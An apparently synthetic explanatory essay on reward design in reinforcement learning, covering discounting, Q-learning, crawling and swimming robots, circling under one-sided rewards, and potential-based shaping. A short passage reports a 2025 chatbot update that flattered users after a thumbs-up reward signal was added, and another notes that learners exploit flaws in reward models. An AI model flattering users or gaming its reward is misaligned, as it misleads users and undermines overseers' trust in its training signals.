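# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how the specified reward shapes behaviour, and whether what is learned is self-taught

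## What is a reward, and who decides what it is?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after it acts, and a learning method uses that number to adjust the program so that actions with good results become more likely. In the basic form of the method, nobody shows the program a correct action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build strong players of backgammon and Go, drive simulated racing cars and control robots, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto traces the name to animal experiments, where reinforcement meant an event that makes a response more likely to recur in the same situation.

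### The cycle and the sum

The standard description of reinforcement learning divides the world into the learner, which textbooks call the agent, and the environment, which is everything the learner cannot change at will. At each time step, the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) drive back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. How quickly searching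 drains the battery and how often people bring cans are facts about the environment, which the robot doesn't need to know in advance.

What the learner is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, and usually a sum in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Suppose the robot collects one can in its first step, none in its second and four in its third. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24. With γ = 0.5, it is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. With γ = 0, only the first step counts, and the return is 1.

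Discounting is useful in tasks that never end, where a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, leaving no finite totals to compare. A discounted sum stays finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the learner "dies" at each step and earns nothing more.

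Somebody has to pick the discount factor γ, and the choice can reverse which behaviour is best even when the rewards and the environment stay the same. In one of the exercises in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a learner keeps returning to the same junction. Going left gives a reward of 1 at once and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 at once and 2 on the way back. The discounted reward for a round trip is 1 to the left and 2γ to the right, so left is better when γ is below 0.5, right is better when it is above, and they tie at exactly 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is about 5.26 for always going left and about 9.47 for always going right.

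### Policies, values and one step of learning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the learner choosing each available action in each state. A value function gives the return the learner can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy from then on, so the same state can have very different values under different policies. In a grid example from the same chapter, leaving one special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the learner to the far side of the grid, near an edge where bumping into the wall brings a penalty of 1. For a learner that moves at random, the special square has a value of only 8.8, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the learner is likely to bump into the wall afterwards. For a learner that moves as well as possible, the value is 24.4, because it goes straight back and collects the 10 again.

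Most of the best-known learning methods work by estimating values from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps one estimate for every pair of state and action, written Q: the return to expect from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

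The step size α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the can robot has γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and its current estimate for searching with a high battery is 5. It searches and finds one can, so the reward is 1, but the battery drops to low. In the low state, its estimates are 2 for searching, 3 for waiting and 4 for recharging. The update uses the highest of these, which gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. This is 0.4 below the old estimate, and since α is 0.5, the estimate moves half that distance, to 4.8. The estimate for searching fell even though the robot found a can, because the update also included the value of the low-battery state that followed. Repeated over many steps, such updates make the estimates for earlier actions reflect the distant rewards or penalties they led to.

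### The best policy and the one that training produces

An optimal policy is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of every other policy, from every state. The reward function, the environment and the discount factor determine which policies are optimal, whether or not anyone trains an agent. An optimal policy may not be what the designer intended (the designer being whoever chooses the reward function, the training environment and the learning method). Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Escaping returns 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so every policy that eventually escapes is optimal, and the robot shows no improvement. A reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze fixes this, as does a discount factor below 1.

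The learned policy is the policy that training produces, and it depends on more than the reward. Optimal policies are often infeasible to compute. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving the equations for its optimal values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon still played the game with exceptional skill. Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all positions, but not in those that occur in games against experts.

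The learned policy also depends on which actions the learner happened to try. At the earlier junction with γ = 0.9, right is the better choice. If a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks the first tie by going left, it earns 1. Its estimate for left then rises above 0, its estimate for right stays at 0, and it goes left forever. The reward function was fine, but the learner did not explore, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. According to Barto, Q-learning with a table of estimates is certain to reach the optimal values if the step size shrinks in the right way over time and the learner never stops trying every action in every state. No real training run meets the second condition, though many come close enough for practical purposes.

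When a trained system does something odd, the behaviour may be optimal under its reward, or learning may have failed. Watching the behaviour is often not enough to tell which, so one has to work out what behaviour leads to high reward.

### Who writes the number

A programmer usually decides what the reward is. In *The Reward Problem*, Kory Mathewson (2024) argues that rewards come from humans. His simplest example is cart-pole, a classic test in which the learner moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. People designed the simulated physics, decided that a longer balance is better, and wrote a function to compute the reward. People also helped define the reward for DeepMind's Go program, though it seems to come from the game itself: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other step. The end of a game of Go is not always clear-cut, so the developers had to adopt a particular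 set of rules under which a computer can score any final position.

Other rewards depend more on the designer's judgment. People who knew the video game Dota well designed the reward for OpenAI's Dota-playing system by picking a set of signals from the game and weighting each by how important they thought it was. Sony's designers rewarded a simulated racing car for its progress around the track. Behind a fast enough opponent, the car learned to follow and collect the reward without risking a crash, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

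In a physical machine, the reward often comes from a sensor, but a person chose the sensor and decided which readings are good. For a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical, the reward may be the measured rate of production. For a robot learning to walk or crawl, it may be proportional to forward motion.

People can also judge outputs case by case. For language models, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer (*RubricHub*, 2026). The reward model then scores the learner's output instead of people. Developers can also use feedback from ordinary users, with mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Willison (2025),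 a software developer, highlighted OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

When a program can check the result, designers often prefer to let it determine the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints reward functions that do this, each a few lines long. One returns 1 if the answer follows a prescribed layout and 0 if it does not. Another compares the final answer with the known solution. A third runs the model's code against a set of tests and returns the share it passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends these checks because they take little compute and give the same score every time, whereas a learned reward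 model is an approximation with flaws the learner can exploit. The checks only work for tasks whose answers can be verified, which excludes judging whether a reply is helpful.

For tasks in between, the grader may be another language model working from a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for faults. The grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give 5 for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and −4 for claiming false certainty. An answer that gives the urgent advice with false certainty and doesn't ask about medication scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. The choice of grader can matter as much as the list. One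 learner in the paper's experiments scored 0.37 on medical questions after training under one grader and 0.46 under another, even though the first grader agreed more closely with the reference judges.

This automation still depends on people, who now write the tasks, tests and rubrics, and that work has become a trade. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Several put the price of one training task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and a founder told them that making a grader hard to cheat takes "many many iterations".

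Yet the textbook diagram of the cycle draws the reward as an arrow from the environment to the learner, as if it were weather. Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems*, follow the convention and write that the environment provides the reward, although they also state that modellers decide what the rewards are. The convention has a good reason behind it. In Sutton and Barto's scheme the boundary of the learner marks the limit of its control, and the reward must lie beyond that limit because it defines the task: a learner that could set its own reward at will would have nothing to learn. They place the reward outside the learner even when a circuit inside the robot's own body computes it. So the arrow is a statement about control, and it is easy to misread as one about authorship. Ivanov reports that the built-in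 reward counts as one of the weakest points of the whole approach, since for many human goals it is far from obvious what the number should be. (That some such number exists for every goal is a further assumption, the reward hypothesis.)

### Three meanings of "self-taught"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits the training method of the Chinese company DeepSeek with letting models "evolve reasoning skills autonomously", and describes the resulting behaviours as spontaneous and not pre-programmed. It also attributes part of the method's success to its focus on tasks with a checkable reward. Both claims can be true, even if a person wrote the reward, because "self-taught" has at least three meanings.

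"Self-taught" can mean that the system learned without examples to copy. The can robot learned this way, since nobody recorded a skilled can-collector for it to imitate. Some researchers would still call the reward a kind of teaching, and Ivanov describes it as supervision. Barto sees some truth in that but distinguishes reward from supervision because a reward evaluates the action taken and never indicates which action would have been best.

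"Self-taught" can also mean that the system learned without built-in knowledge of the task. The can robot fits this meaning less well. Its designers saw that recharging a full battery "would always be foolish" and left that action off the list, so the robot never had to find this out. They also decided that the robot needed to know only its battery level.

"Self-taught" can also mean that the system learned in pursuit of an aim it chose. The can-collecting robot did not choose its aim, because Sutton and Barto decided that the reward for each can would be 1.

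Someone with the training data and the code can determine whether a system had examples to copy and what knowledge its designers built in, though the answers will often be a matter of degree. Whether the system chose its aim is only partly a factual question. We can look up who wrote the reward function, but we also need a view on what choosing an aim involves and whether an aim that came from someone else can ever become the system's own.

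The remaining questions are how far the reward determines what a system ends up doing, and who is responsible when that behaviour is impressive or disastrous.

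## What does a learner do when forward and backward movement are added into one reward?

A small robot that learns to crawl is one of the simplest machines for showing how a reward shapes behaviour. *The Crawler, a Class Room Demonstrator for Reinforcement Learning* (Tokic, Fessler and Ertel, 2009) describes one with a single two-jointed arm, which moves by putting the end of the arm on the floor and pulling. Nobody programs the stroke. The robot tries joint movements, and the reward is a sensor's measurement of how far each one moved the body. After about 15 seconds the robot crawls forward. (Ravensburg-Weingarten University of Applied Sciences' *Learning by Reinforcement* gives about 20 seconds, and five to ten minutes for a bigger model with four arms and eight joints.) *The Crawling Robot* (Tokic) shows it on carpet, a foam mat, linoleum, a desk and a wet, slippery desk. The robot learns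 different gaits on different surfaces, although the reward stays the same.

A simulated version has been an exercise in an AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, for years. DeNero and Klein wrote its whole reward in one line of *crawler.py*, as the new position minus the old position, so moving forward gives a positive number and moving backward a negative one. The arm has 9 positions and the hand 13, which makes 117 postures, and each action shifts one joint by one notch. The learner observes only its posture, not where it is on the floor.

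### Why rocking earns nothing

Call the robot's position x₀ at the start, x₁ after one move, and so on. Without discounting, the total reward after n moves is

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

Every position between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total, called a telescoping sum, is therefore the net distance travelled. A robot that rocks 4 cm forward and 4 cm back has a total of 0 after every full swing, however long it rocks.

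A crawling robot does better because it can return to the same posture at a different place on the floor. The loop sum is the total reward it collects on such a round trip through the postures. There are only 117 postures, so a long run must revisit some of them repeatedly. Any run therefore splits into loops and at most 116 other moves, and over a long run the loops account for nearly all of the total reward. The best long-run behaviour is to repeat the loop with the highest reward per move.

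In DeNero and Klein's geometry, a loop sum is positive when the hand touches down farther ahead of the body than where it lifts off. While the hand is in the air, moving a joint leaves the body where it is, and the reward is 0. While the hand is on the floor, its tip stays put and the body slides towards it or away from it. Reversing a joint movement reverses the slide exactly, so swinging one joint back and forth has a loop sum of zero. In a full stroke, the intermediate distances also cancel, leaving the hand's distance ahead of the body at touchdown minus its distance ahead at lift-off.

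Suppose the simulated robot lowers its arm two notches with the hand stretched out, pulls the hand in seven notches, raises the arm two notches and stretches the hand out again. The formulas in the file give a loop sum of about 56 units for these 18 moves, and the robot's body is 80 units long. Nine of the moves earn nothing, and the one that lifts the hand off the floor loses about half a unit. This loop is only an illustration, and there may well be faster ones. The same loop in reverse has a sum of −56. If a programmer accidentally swapped the two positions in the reward, the robot would learn to crawl backward just as competently.

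The total reward from a repeated cycle of movements depends on the learner's surroundings as well as on how the reward is defined. Tsang, Tong and colleagues (2018), in *Self-learning how to swim at low Reynolds number*, simulated a microscopic swimmer made of three spheres joined in a row by rods that lengthen and shorten. Its reward was the distance its centre moved in the chosen direction, with backward movement counted as negative. At that scale, viscosity stops a swimmer from coasting, and any stroke that looks the same when played backwards gets nowhere, a result physicists call the scallop theorem. The swimmer learned a stroke that works, which physicists already knew. When Tsang and colleagues put it on a surface with friction and switched learning off, the same stroke only moved it back and forth on the spot. With learning on, it soon found a second stroke that worked. The second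 stroke also worked in the fluid, but a swimmer that kept learning there returned to the first, which was faster.

Rocking earns nothing only where moving a joint back undoes what moving it forward did. This isn't true on some surfaces, as students found when they recorded a crawler's rewards in a table, and some robots are designed so that it isn't true. The inchworm robot in *T4a-rl*, a 2025–26 assignment from Czech Technical University, has scaly pads that slide more easily one way than the other, so it can move forward by bending and straightening through the same postures. The signed reward handles this correctly because it depends on where the body went, however the joints moved.

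### What a backward centimetre costs

Designers don't have to count a backward centimetre as exactly cancelling a forward one. They can reward forward movement more than they charge for backward movement, or the other way round. Let the reward be

reward = forward distance − w × backward distance

where the weight w is the designer's choice. With w = 1, this is the signed reward of the Berkeley crawler. With w = 0, it is a one-sided reward, which pays for progress and does not charge for losing it.

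Take a robot with three options. It can rock, which moves it 4 cm forward and 4 cm back in two moves. It can crawl, which moves it 5 cm forward and then lets it slip 2 cm back, in four moves. Or it can stand still. The distances are invented, and the results that follow are plain arithmetic on them, not measurements. The average reward per move is

- rocking: (4 − 4w)/2 = 2 − 2w
- crawling: (5 − 2w)/4
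- standing still: 0

| w | Rocking | Crawling | Standing still | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1.75 | 0 | rocking |
| 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 | rocking |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | rocking and crawling tie |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | crawling |
| 2 | −2 | 0.25 | 0 | crawling |
| 2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | crawling and standing still tie |
| 3 | −4 | −0.25 | 0 | standing still |

Rocking and crawling give equal reward when 2 − 2w = (5 − 2w)/4, or w = 0.5. The reward for crawling falls to zero when 5 = 2w, or w = 2.5. So rocking gives the most reward when w is below 0.5, crawling when w is between 0.5 and 2.5, and standing still when w is above 2.5. A robot that learns well does whatever gives the most reward, so it gets across the room only when that is crawling.

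The width of the middle range depends on how slippery the floor is. On a more slippery floor, where the crawling robot slides back 4 cm of every 5, crawling earns the most reward only for w between 0.75 and 1.25. The more the robot slips, the narrower the range around 1 becomes. Only w = 1 works for every crawl that makes headway, because rocking and standing still both earn 0 and the crawl earns more than 0. For any w below 1, rocking has a positive loop sum and beats a slow enough crawl, while for any w above 1, a crawl that slips enough has a negative loop sum and loses to standing still.

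That argument is about which behaviour is best, but a designer must also consider which behaviour training will find. In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2026) simulated a crawler loosely modelled on an octopus arm. It consists of a line of suckers joined by springs, and a wave of contraction runs along it automatically. The learner controls only which suckers grip. The task was to move fast in one direction. The reward was the crawler's speed whenever it moved forward and a flat −1 whenever it moved backward, however slightly. They chose this rule "after several trials" because it effectively promoted fast crawling.

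A flat penalty for moving backward punishes a small slip as heavily as a large one. If a crawler moves backward in one step out of ten, its average speed in the other nine has to exceed 1/9, or about 0.11 in the model's units, before its average reward rises above zero. The penalty worked for this crawler, but a designer who applied the same rule to a machine that cannot avoid slipping could end up with one that learns not to move.

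In the first row of the table, w = −1, the learner is rewarded for absolute distance, so every centimetre counts as a gain in either direction. Rocking then earns 4 per move and crawling 1.75, so the best policy is to rock back and forth with swings as large and quick as possible. Few designers would choose this reward on purpose, but it is easy to create by accident with a sensor that measures how far a wheel has turned without recording the direction.

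### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of a one-sided movement reward involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. A learner riding at random would almost never reach the goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

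A bicycle can't reverse, so the learner rides in circles instead of rocking back and forth. It earns reward for the half of each lap that approaches the goal and isn't penalized for riding away.

Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre of approach and nothing for moving away, and the goal is far away. A lap of radius r brings the bicycle 2r metres closer before taking it back out, over a ride of 2πr metres. Circling therefore earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden whatever the radius, so this reward does not favour a circle of 20 metres over one of 50. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. Without discounting, circling forever earns more than any finite reward for arriving. With discounting, a straight ride towards a distant goal can be worth more than circling, because laps far in the future count for almost nothing.

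This calculation is simple geometry and does not come from Randløv and Alstrøm. Their remark establishes that circling earned reward. Whether it was the optimal policy or just a rewarding one that the learner found first depends on the discount factor, the distance and the reward at the goal.

Klassen's slides, prepared for a talk on an earlier paper, reduce the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A loop of one step right and one step left adds up to −2, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step right to help the learner along, a step right earns 2, a step left still earns −1, and each loop adds up to +1. Without discounting, the learner then always gains by doing another loop before collecting the 100.

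Subtracting 3 for every step to the left fixes this, because the rewards around the loop then sum to −2 again. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that don't balance in this way. Their general remedy is potential-based shaping, which, as Wiewiora (2003) describes it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, guarantees that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the added reward.

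Tutorials now routinely teach the balanced version. In GAMA's *Sensors, Movement Rewards*, a lesson for users of a simulation platform, a learner searching for food gains 2 for every unit it moves closer and loses 2 for every unit it moves away. It also loses 0.01 per step and gains 100 for reaching the food. If it moves 1.5 units closer in one step and 1.5 units away in the next, it gains 3, loses 3 and ends up with a net loss of 0.02, so it has no reason to circle.

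### Discounting brings rocking back

The cancellation in the signed reward is exact only when all rewards count equally. With a discount factor below 1, each forward stroke comes one step before the backward stroke that cancels it, and so counts for slightly more. Let the strokes be worth +1 and −1 in turn, forward first. The return is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.53 when γ is 0.9. The robot is going nowhere, and its return is positive.

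A crawl that gains a steady g per move has a return of g/(1 − γ), or 10g at γ = 0.9. Rocking therefore beats any crawl that gains less than about 0.053 per move. At γ = 0.5 the crawl would have to gain more than 0.33 per move, and at γ = 0.99 only 0.005. (These figures, like the others in this example, are arithmetic and not experimental results.)

If the robot can also stand still, it does better to make one forward stroke and stop, for a reward of 1, than to rock. Rocking is mainly a problem for robots that have to move at every step.

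Real crawls are rarely steady, and the part that earns no reward often comes first. Suppose the robot from the table, with w = 1, has to spend two moves lifting and stretching its arm before it can pull. Crawling then earns 0, 0, +5 and −2 in a repeating cycle, while rocking alternates between +4 and −4. The return from crawling is (5γ² − 2γ³)/(1 − γ⁴) and from rocking 4/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9, crawling returns about 7.5 and rocking about 2.1. At γ = 0.5, crawling returns about 1.1 and rocking about 2.7. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.70. If the robot can also stop after one stroke, crawling needs a γ of about 0.81 to beat stopping.

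Tsang and colleagues observed this kind of switch in a swimmer with four spheres. Each learning step lengthened or shortened one rod, so keeping still was not an option. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. After 5,000 learning steps, the outcome depended on the discount factor:

- at 0.2 or below, the swimmer moved back and forth in two strokes and had no net travel
- at 0.3 to 0.4, it swam with a four-stroke gait that was not the best available
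- at 0.5 or above, it learned the best gait, which has six strokes

The six-stroke gait includes strokes that move the swimmer backward, which earn an immediate negative reward. Only a learner that weights later rewards heavily enough will use these strokes. Longer bodies need longer gaits, and the discount factor needed to learn them rises with the number of spheres. Learning was much quicker on the surface with friction, where the three-sphere swimmer's good gait involved no backward steps.

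Tsang and colleagues also found that a higher discount factor (γ) can give worse results when training is short. With only 100 learning steps, the share of four-sphere swimmers that found the best gait peaked at a γ of about 0.5. With 500 steps, it peaked at about 0.7. A learner that gives great weight to distant rewards has to estimate more of the future before its estimates are useful.

The threshold can be much closer to 1. Bailey and Guy (2025), in *Optimizing Metachronal Paddling with Reinforcement Learning at Low Reynolds Number*, simulated a microscopic swimmer with pairs of stiff paddles along its body. They rewarded it for net displacement, counting forward movement as positive and backward movement as negative, and required at least one pair to move at every step. They trained a two-paddle version 100 times at each of several settings. With the longest training, it learned the fastest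 stroke every time at γ = 0.99 and a slower stroke every time at γ = 0.98. At γ = 0.97, it never learned to swim effectively at any training length they tried.

One likely reason such a small change matters so much is that a paddle can make a long sweep before it has to return. Bailey and Guy gave each paddle 11 positions, so it can travel ten moves in one direction. If a machine repeats ten strokes of +1 followed by ten of −1 forever, then at γ = 0.97 its return is higher than that of any steady crawl gaining less than about 0.15 per move. For single alternating strokes, that threshold is only 0.015. At γ = 0.99, the threshold for ten-move sweeps falls to 0.05. The longer a machine can go forward before it has to go back, the higher the discount factor must be for a steady crawl to have the higher return. Bailey and Guy do not make this calculation, but they chose discount factors close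 to 1 to make the learner farsighted, and used 0.999 for swimmers with three and four pairs of paddles.

### Adding two opposite tasks

A designer who wants a robot that can go both ways might train a single policy on the sum of two rewards, one for going forward, equal to the signed distance moved, and one for going backward, equal to its negative. These rewards cancel on every move. A move of 3 cm forward, for example, earns +3 from the first and −3 from the second. Crawling forward, crawling backward, rocking and standing still therefore all have a return of exactly 0, at any discount factor, so every policy is optimal.

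When the forward and backward rewards cancel, any remaining term in the reward, however small, decides the behaviour. If the reward slightly penalises the energy used in moving, the best policy is to stand still. If the robot gets a bonus for every step in which it has not fallen over, the best policy is to hold whatever posture is safest. With neither term, the learned policy depends on arbitrary details such as the initial estimates and how the program breaks ties.

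Unequal weights favour moving only in the direction with the larger weight. If forward movement has a weight of 0.6 and backward movement 0.4, the sum is 0.2 times the signed distance, which gives the robot a small but unambiguous incentive to keep crawling forward. One-sided rewards don't help either. If the forward task rewards only forward movement and the backward task rewards only backward movement, the sum is the absolute distance moved, and the best policy is to shake back and forth.

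The designer can avoid this problem by rewarding only one direction at a time. One way is to include the current command in the state and give the forward reward when the command is "forward" and the backward reward when it is "backward". Another is to train a separate policy for each direction, as Google researchers did with a walking robot.

Secondary terms can also change the outcome when the movement reward does not cancel out. *Navigation of a Three-Link Microswimmer via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a swimmer rewarded only for its velocity towards a target with one whose reward also accounted for energy use. The two swimmers developed different strokes.

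Bailey and Guy's reward counted only displacement and left out energy use. Across five training runs at each paddle spacing, the swimmers' speeds hardly varied, while their efficiency varied more. With two pairs of paddles, the fastest stroke was about 1.6 times as fast as the best back-to-front stroke, which resembles what many animals do, but the back-to-front stroke was more efficient. Bailey and Guy considered training for efficiency instead, but noted that rewarding the efficiency of each single move would not achieve this. One alternative they mention is to reward speed and penalise work, though the designer would then have another weight to choose.

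## Which rewards give the same behaviour, and which behaviours can no reward specify?

Two reward functions can look different and still have the same optimal policies. The simplest example is doubling every reward, which doubles every return, so the policies with the highest return stay the same. Adding something to a reward can change which policies are optimal, as happened with the circling bicycle. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

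### The theorem and its proof

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Designers usually give higher potentials to states nearer the goal, but the theorem holds for any choice of numbers. Each time the learner moves from a state s to a state s′, add to its reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The policies that are optimal with this addition are exactly those that were optimal without it.

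The proof, which Klassen sets out in his slides, takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the exact value of what Q-learning estimates for action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average and max picks the best next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γ·Φ(s′) and take it away again:

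Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, and the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ (R + F) + γ·max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with F added. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the new task. These are the old optimal values minus Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s, so the best action in each state doesn't change. The value of any other policy also changes by subtracting Φ(s), so each policy falls as far short of the optimum as it did before shaping.

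Adding up F along a path shows what happens to the extra reward. As with the crawler's distances, the intermediate terms cancel, and after T steps the discounted total is

γᵀ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, and what remains depends only on where the learner started. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still carry a positive shaping reward, though no amount of looping raises the total.

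A potential can therefore guide a learner towards a task but can't define one. Suppose the crawling robot starts at position 0 and its entire reward is γ·x′ − x, where x is its old position and x′ its new one. Rocking, crawling and standing still then all have a return of 0. The signed reward from the previous section, x′ − x, equals this reward plus (1 − γ)·x′. With discounting, the extra term is a small reward at every step, proportional to how far forward the robot is. Rocking had a positive return because the robot spent half its time ahead of where it started.

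Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward that doesn't come from a potential can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The theorem does not show that every useful bonus must come from a potential, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read it that way. In Klassen's row of positions, the bonus for stepping right failed only because the learner could step back and earn it again. If the learner could not step left, the bonus would be harmless, but the designer would have to know that stepping left was impossible. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

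### Potentials where the task ends

In a task that ends, the term γᵀ·Φ(last state) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on what the learner did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the worthless state and 100 + 10γ for entering the good one, so the learner should prefer the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

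Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero. This doesn't work, because the same imbalance can sit one step earlier. The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last step takes back everything the learner gained on the way. In Klassen's row the repaired bonus, 3 for each step right and −3 for each step left, corresponds to potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Going straight to the goal originally earns −1 three times and then 100, which makes 97. With a potential of zero at the goal, the shaped rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 91, which again make 97. (Klassen's diagram gives the goal a potential of 9. This is harmless there because the goal is the only ending, so every route that finishes gains the same 9.)

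A time limit counts as an ending too, so if the designer stops each attempt after 200 steps, the potential must be zero in whatever state the learner has reached at step 200, even if that state has its ordinary potential earlier in an attempt. The potentials may also change during training, provided each step uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep revising potentials that come from a model trained on images and text.

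### The same constant at every step

In a task that never ends, adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy's discounted total rises by c/(1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), the shaping term γΦ − Φ equals c.

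In a task that can end, an attempt lasting T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). For a positive c this is larger the longer the attempt lasts, and for a negative c it is a larger loss. Take a robot with γ = 0.9 that can reach a goal in 10 steps for a reward of 10, fall into a pit in 2 steps for a reward of −1, or wander forever for nothing. Its returns are:

| c | Goal | Pit | Wandering | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
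| −2 | −9.15 | −4.70 | −20 | pit |
| 0 | 3.87 | −0.90 | 0 | goal |
| 2 | 16.90 | 2.90 | 20 | wandering |

Reaching the goal is the robot's best choice only when c is between about −1.03 and 1.11. If c is higher, the robot does best to stall, and if c is lower, it does best to end the attempt as fast as it can, even by failing.

The rule about final states gives a way to fix this problem. Since the final potential must be zero, the last step has to add c/(1 − γ) to the reward instead of c. This is the discounted total that the shift would have added if the episode never ended. With c = 2, it is 20, and all three options then gain exactly 20. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier paper on constant shifts overlooked this condition.

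Designers often want the distortion. Cart-pole usually gives +1 for every step the pole stays up, because the goal is to keep it up as long as possible. In mountain car, another standard test, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and a reward of −1 per step favours getting out quickly. Getting out is the only way to end the episode early, so the car can't escape the penalty by failing. The distortion also happens by accident. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by a language model, warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the ending.

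### Same optimum, different speed

If the only reward in cart-pole is a penalty for dropping the pole, the learner can't tell upright positions apart until it has crashed often enough. Course slides from Brown University (2024) suggest using minus the pole's angle from vertical as a potential, which gives the learner early evidence that tipping is bad. Adding the potential doesn't change the optimal policy, but is meant to help the learner find it sooner.

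The theorem does not guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount.

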